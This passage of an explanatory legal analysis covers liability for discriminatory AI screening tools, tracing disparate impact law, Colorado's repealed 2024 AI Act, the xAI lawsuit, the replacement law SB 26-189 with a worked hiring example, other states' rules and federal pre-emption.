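The danger is greatest for a company that cannot afford to justify its tool. A firm with 40 employees, for example, might buy a screener with an impact ratio of 0.7. A validation study could cost more than the software. The cheapest response may be to interview a few more people from the disadvantaged group to raise the ratio above 0.8, but doing so could itself be intentional discrimination.

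But the firm can instead drop the tool, ask the vendor for a version with a smaller disparity, use a simple work sample, or defend the tool if it is related to the job. The argument about quotas is therefore a better reason to create clear and affordable ways to prove that a test is valid than to end liability altogether.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, makes the opposite argument in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She points out that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She argues that the main question in a disparate impact case, whether the tool measures what the job requires, still works for such systems.

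This is a strong point, because a plaintiff can measure a model's effects without understanding how it works. Under Title VII, if the parts of a decision process are too entangled to analyse separately, the court may treat the whole process as a single practice. An applicant may therefore be able to challenge a complex screening tool without identifying the input that caused the disparity.

Still, there are other possible legal tools for opaque systems besides disparate impact. Regulators can require companies to have testing procedures, as they did for automated home valuations, whether or not anyone proves a disparity. A company that discovers a bias and keeps using the system because it likes the result may also be liable for intentional discrimination. But disparate impact is usually the only realistic claim for a rejected applicant who has neither a regulator willing to act nor evidence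 of the company's motive.

AI may even make some disparate impact cases easier to win. Several equally accurate models often exist for the same task, so an expert with access to the training data could look for a fairer one and test it. This was much harder to do with paper exams. It could help applicants meet even the strict standard in the June opinion, if the court gives them access to the data.

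### Who can still sue

| Law | Why disparate impact claims are possible | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991 | Yes, after a charge to the EEOC |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | The statute covers criteria that tend to screen out disabled people | Yes, after a charge in job cases |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) | Yes, after a charge, but courts disagree about job applicants |
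| Fair Housing Act | *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) | Yes, without going to HUD first |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed, and the CFPB now rejects them | Yes, but a court may reject the theory |
| Title VI | Only agency regulations provided for them | No, for disparate impact |

The June opinion affects some laws in the table more than others. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination aside, because the Constitution allows governments more freedom to treat people differently by age than by race. Its reasoning therefore gives Workday little help against the federal age claims in *Mobley*. Disability cases also differ, because a blind applicant does not need statistics on thousands of others to challenge a video interview tool that screens out blind people.

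The largest gap is under Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people cannot sue to enforce disparate impact regulations under that law. This left enforcement to federal agencies, mainly by threatening to withdraw funds. Suppose a police force with a Justice Department grant uses forecasting software that keeps sending officers to Black neighbourhoods. Residents who sue under Title VI must prove that the force intended to discriminate. Since December 2025, the department's regulations have not let it act on the effects alone either.

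The law that lets the FTC act against unfair business practices does not require intent, but private individuals cannot sue under it either, even if the commission does not act. In December 2023, the commission used this law against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The FTC said the errors were more common in mostly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid agreed not to use such technology for security for five years.

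Where private lawsuits are available, they are a limited substitute for public enforcement. The EEOC can demand documents before it decides whether to sue, but a private plaintiff usually has to persuade a judge that the claim is plausible before obtaining them. Many employers also require workers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. These agreements can bind the worker, although the Supreme Court ruled in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that they do not bind the EEOC. Few people can afford to hire a machine learning expert to challenge a single rejected application.

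The Supreme Court could also narrow the remaining claims. It decided its 2015 housing case by five votes to four, and any employer or landlord who is sued can now make the Justice Department's constitutional argument. The right to bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act rests on the Court's own interpretation of the statute. Title VII claims would be harder to narrow because Congress added language on disparate impact to that law in 1991.

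## Have states made developers and deployers liable?

Colorado has gone furthest. In 2024 it passed a law dividing duties between developers and deployers, which the federal order had not done, but it repealed the law in 2026 before enforcing any of it. The replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, contains no duty to prevent discrimination. However, if someone wins a discrimination case under state law over an automated decision, the developer and deployer may each be liable for their share of the fault.

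### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually known as the Colorado AI Act, defined both missing terms. A developer was anyone doing business in the state who developed an AI system, or deliberately changed one in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer was anyone doing business there who used a "high-risk" system, meaning one that made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about matters such as work, housing, credit, insurance or health care. An employer that retrained a vendor's résumé screener on its own data could therefore be both a developer and a deployer.

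The definition of algorithmic discrimination resembled the one in Executive Order 14091, but covered "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact instead of "unjustified" ones. It did not require intent.

Developers and deployers each had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer's duty covered only the system's "intended and contracted uses". If a landlord used a hiring tool to choose tenants, the landlord had to consider the risks, but the vendor normally did not.

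The act also listed specific tasks. A company that completed its tasks was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the state's attorney general could try to disprove this.

- **Developers** had to tell deployers what kind of data they had trained the system on, how they had tested it for discrimination, and what they had done to reduce the risk. If they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, they had to warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days.
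- **Deployers** had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. They had to tell people about the system before a decision, explain an unfavourable result, and offer a chance to correct data and appeal. They also had 90 days to report discrimination to the attorney general.

Employers with fewer than 50 workers could skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions, but still owed reasonable care.

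The act also made NIST's voluntary risk framework one of the standards for judging whether a deployer's programme was reasonable. Because the act referred to the framework's "latest version", the White House's instruction to NIST to remove references to diversity could have changed what counted as reasonable in Colorado.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it and had to rely on other discrimination laws, which the act left in place. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* gives the civil penalty as $20,000 per violation.

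### Did the act impose joint and several liability?

The 2024 act gave each developer and deployer its own duty and provided no damages for victims. Some descriptions say that it made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for the full damages, but the text has no such clause.

The heading of the replacement's liability section may have encouraged the mistake. It includes the words "no joint and several liability", which suggests that lawmakers were removing such liability. Lawmakers had also discussed it in August 2025, when they considered revising the 2024 act, but they did not adopt it.

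### How the act fell

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers could not agree on what to change. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) instead moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes it as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially pre-empting state AI laws. Trump cited Colorado's act as an example, arguing that it might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

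xAI, the company that develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI said the act would make developers abandon truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

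The free speech argument fits the act poorly because the act covered decisions such as hiring and lending. A general chatbot was exempt unless it became a substantial factor in such a decision. But the exemption required the chatbot's usage policy to ban discriminatory or harmful content, and that requirement gave xAI something more specific to object to.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department argued in a press release that the act violated equal protection in two ways. The act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which the department says pushes them to discriminate, and it exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

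The second argument was probably stronger. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded a company's use of AI solely to widen its applicant pool in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Courts are very sceptical of state laws that favour people by race. But the exemption applied only to duties under the Colorado act, so it did not authorise anything that Title VII prohibits.

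On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement. HR Dive reports that both sides had asked for the pause, so the pause is not evidence that the judge thought xAI would win. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the old act over the summer.

Most of the replacement law, including its repeal of the 2024 duties, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Those duties therefore seem to have formally taken effect on 30 June 2026. This has made little practical difference, since only Weiser could enforce them.

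### What the replacement requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the term "algorithmic discrimination". It covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, meaning that their output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants.

Some uses that can produce bias fall outside the act. Lawmakers excluded advertising, where HUD had warned that algorithms can show housing ads mostly to white users. They also excluded tools that only summarise information for a human reader. An employer that chooses whom to interview from AI summaries of résumés might therefore have no duties under the act, even if the summaries describe women less favourably.

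Developers must tell deployers the tool's intended uses, the categories of its training data, and its known limitations and risks, and must provide instructions for human review. They no longer have to report how they tested for discrimination. The change from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks to "known" ones also weakens the incentive to test, because a developer that doesn't check for disparities won't have any known ones to disclose.

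A deployer has four main duties:

1. Before using the tool, it must give people clear notice. A prominent public notice near the point of application is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played.
3. If the person asks, it must explain how to correct inaccurate personal data. This does not extend to scores, predictions or opinions.
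4. If the person asks, it must offer "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the underlying evidence, and not simply accept the tool's output. For a job applicant, that would mean reading the résumé itself. But an employer that rejects 20,000 applicants a year could argue it cannot reasonably do this for everyone who asks.

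Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation he thinks can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so few staff, the department will probably depend heavily on complaints.

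The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January. Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft would extend duties to "midstream developers", companies in the middle of the supply chain. In an October cover letter, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. More time is reasonable for the detailed rules, but companies have had the text of the main duties since May.

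### How the replacement divides liability

The liability section applies when someone sues under Colorado's discrimination laws over a decision that a covered tool materially influenced. Either a developer or a deployer "may be held liable", and the court must allocate fault between them according to their relative responsibility.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". If an employer decides whom to dismiss using a tool built for scheduling shifts, the vendor is not liable under this section. In March, Polis had released draft language that divided liability in a similar way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

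It is unclear how far the section expands vendors' liability. Applicants can argue that it makes vendors proper defendants in any discrimination case about their tools. Vendors can answer that the act creates no new right to sue, so an applicant must first show that an existing law covers the vendor. Colorado's employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers, though it also prohibits others from helping employers discriminate. If courts accept the vendors' reading, applicants will face much the same dispute as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

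The act preserves joint and several liability where existing law allows it, but does not create it. Colorado largely abolished such liability for negligence and similar claims in 1986.

The act also voids some contract terms. A vendor cannot require an employer to cover the vendor's liability for its own discriminatory acts under Colorado law, and an employer cannot require a vendor to cover the employer's. Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their AI contracts immediately. The ban should mainly help small employers with little bargaining power. Companies can still buy insurance, and a vendor that met its documentation duties can still ask for protection against uses it never intended.

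### One dispute under both laws

Suppose a Denver hotel company with 400 employees buys a tool that a vendor sells for screening front-desk applicants. The tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 and deducts points for career breaks. The vendor recommends interviewing everyone who scores at least 50 but lets customers change the threshold, and the hotel company raises it to 75.

Of 300 male and 300 female applicants, 180 men (60%) and 150 women (50%) would have passed at the recommended threshold, an impact ratio of 0.83. At the hotel company's threshold of 75, 90 men (30%) and 54 women (18%) pass, and the ratio falls to 0.60. The vendor's design produced a disparity, and the company's threshold made it worse. A woman who scored 68 sues for lost pay.

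| Issue | Under the 2024 act | Under SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor never tested for differences between men and women | Probably a failure of reasonable care | No violation in itself, but evidence of the vendor's fault in a discrimination case |
| The hotel company raised the threshold without assessing the effect | Probably a failure of reasonable care | No violation in itself, but evidence of the company's fault |
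| The vendor knew about the disparity and did not disclose it | Violation | Violation |
| The hotel company did not tell applicants about the tool | Violation | Violation |
| The woman wants her lost pay | She must sue under another law, which the act does not change | She must sue under another law, and for Colorado claims the court divides the fault |
| The contract makes the hotel company pay the vendor's share | No rule against it | Void for Colorado discrimination claims |

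The vendor would probably argue that a threshold of 75 departed from the tool's documented use. The woman could reply that the vendor had configured the tool to let customers choose the threshold, and a configured use is enough. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their tools' intended uses narrowly and lock settings they do not want customers to change.

If the woman wins under Colorado law, the court might award $50,000 in back pay and find the vendor 60% at fault. The vendor would owe $30,000 and the hotel company $20,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, she may never receive the $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from the hotel company.

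She may still be able to recover it under Title VII, because Colorado cannot reduce an employer's federal liability. The state law is therefore most useful to applicants as an additional way to recover damages from a vendor. Applicants who rely on it alone may recover less than they would from an employer liable for the full amount.

The vendor may also have built the screener on another company's language model. Under SB 26-189, that company counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the model as a component for such tools, but not if the vendor used the model without the company's actual knowledge, as may often happen.

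A chatbot is generally exempt if its usage policy bans using it for consequential decisions and no "person" markets, configures or intends it for such decisions. An employer who asks the chatbot to rank résumés could count as a "person". The employer might then have to give notice and offer human review, while the model developer could avoid liability because it had prohibited that use.

### How other states differ

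Texas, Illinois, California and New Jersey have each dealt with discrimination by AI under a different mix of new and existing law.

| State | Who can be liable | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|
| California, under its civil rights rules on automated decisions at work | Employers and their agents, who can include vendors | No |
| Illinois, under its 2024 amendment on AI in employment | Employers | No |
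| New Jersey, under its general discrimination law | Employers, landlords, lenders and others, even if a vendor built the tool; vendors possibly for assisting them | No |
| Texas, under its 2025 AI act | Developers and deployers | Yes |
| Colorado, under SB 26-189 from 2027 | Developers and deployers, according to fault | Depends on the discrimination law behind the claim |

Texas's AI act applies to both developers and deployers but covers the least conduct. Unequal results alone do not prove intent under the act, so the hotel company's screener would probably not violate it. In Illinois, the hotel company could be liable for the screener's effects, but the amendment does not directly cover the vendor.

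California also has new privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands a hiring tool's ranking, weighs it with other information and has the power to depart from it, the employer falls outside California's rules. The employer would still fall under Colorado's act if the ranking affected whom it hired.

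### Can the federal government override these laws?

The federal government can override state AI laws, but a president cannot do so alone. The Constitution, federal statutes and valid regulations based on those statutes override state law, and an executive order is none of these. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a statute that generally overrides state AI laws.

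Executive Order 14365 therefore relies on indirect pressure. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the Justice Department's intervention in the xAI case to the AI Litigation Task Force that Trump established in the order, and to the National AI Legislative Framework of March 2026. Trump also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. The Commerce Department had not published the list when the Justice Department joined the case, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues.

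In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, had opposed a moratorium, while Polis supported it.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI products cross state borders and that conflicting rules slow American companies as they compete with other countries. Colorado's and California's rules do differ, so an employer hiring in both states has to apply two tests to the same software and write two kinds of notice. A single national standard would be cheaper to follow, especially for small vendors.

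Opponents reply that states have long protected their residents from discrimination, and that a moratorium would remove state rules without replacing them. This objection is strong while Congress has no substitute and federal agencies are giving up disparate impact enforcement. It would be weaker against a statute that set national duties for developers and deployers.

xAI's constitutional claims could achieve part of what Congress has not. Its interstate commerce claim faces a difficult precedent, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law merely because it affected farms in other states. The equal protection claim has lost most of its target, because SB 26-189 contains neither the duty to prevent disparate impact nor the exemption for diversity. EPIC expects that some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot.

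Congress would also find it hard to limit pre-emption to new AI laws. The liability section of SB 26-189 mostly concerns claims under ordinary discrimination law, which California and New Jersey also rely on. Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or allow something that Title VII prohibits. Congress would have to decide whether an applicant who can sue under state law over a recruiter's biased decision should lose that right when the recruiter uses software.
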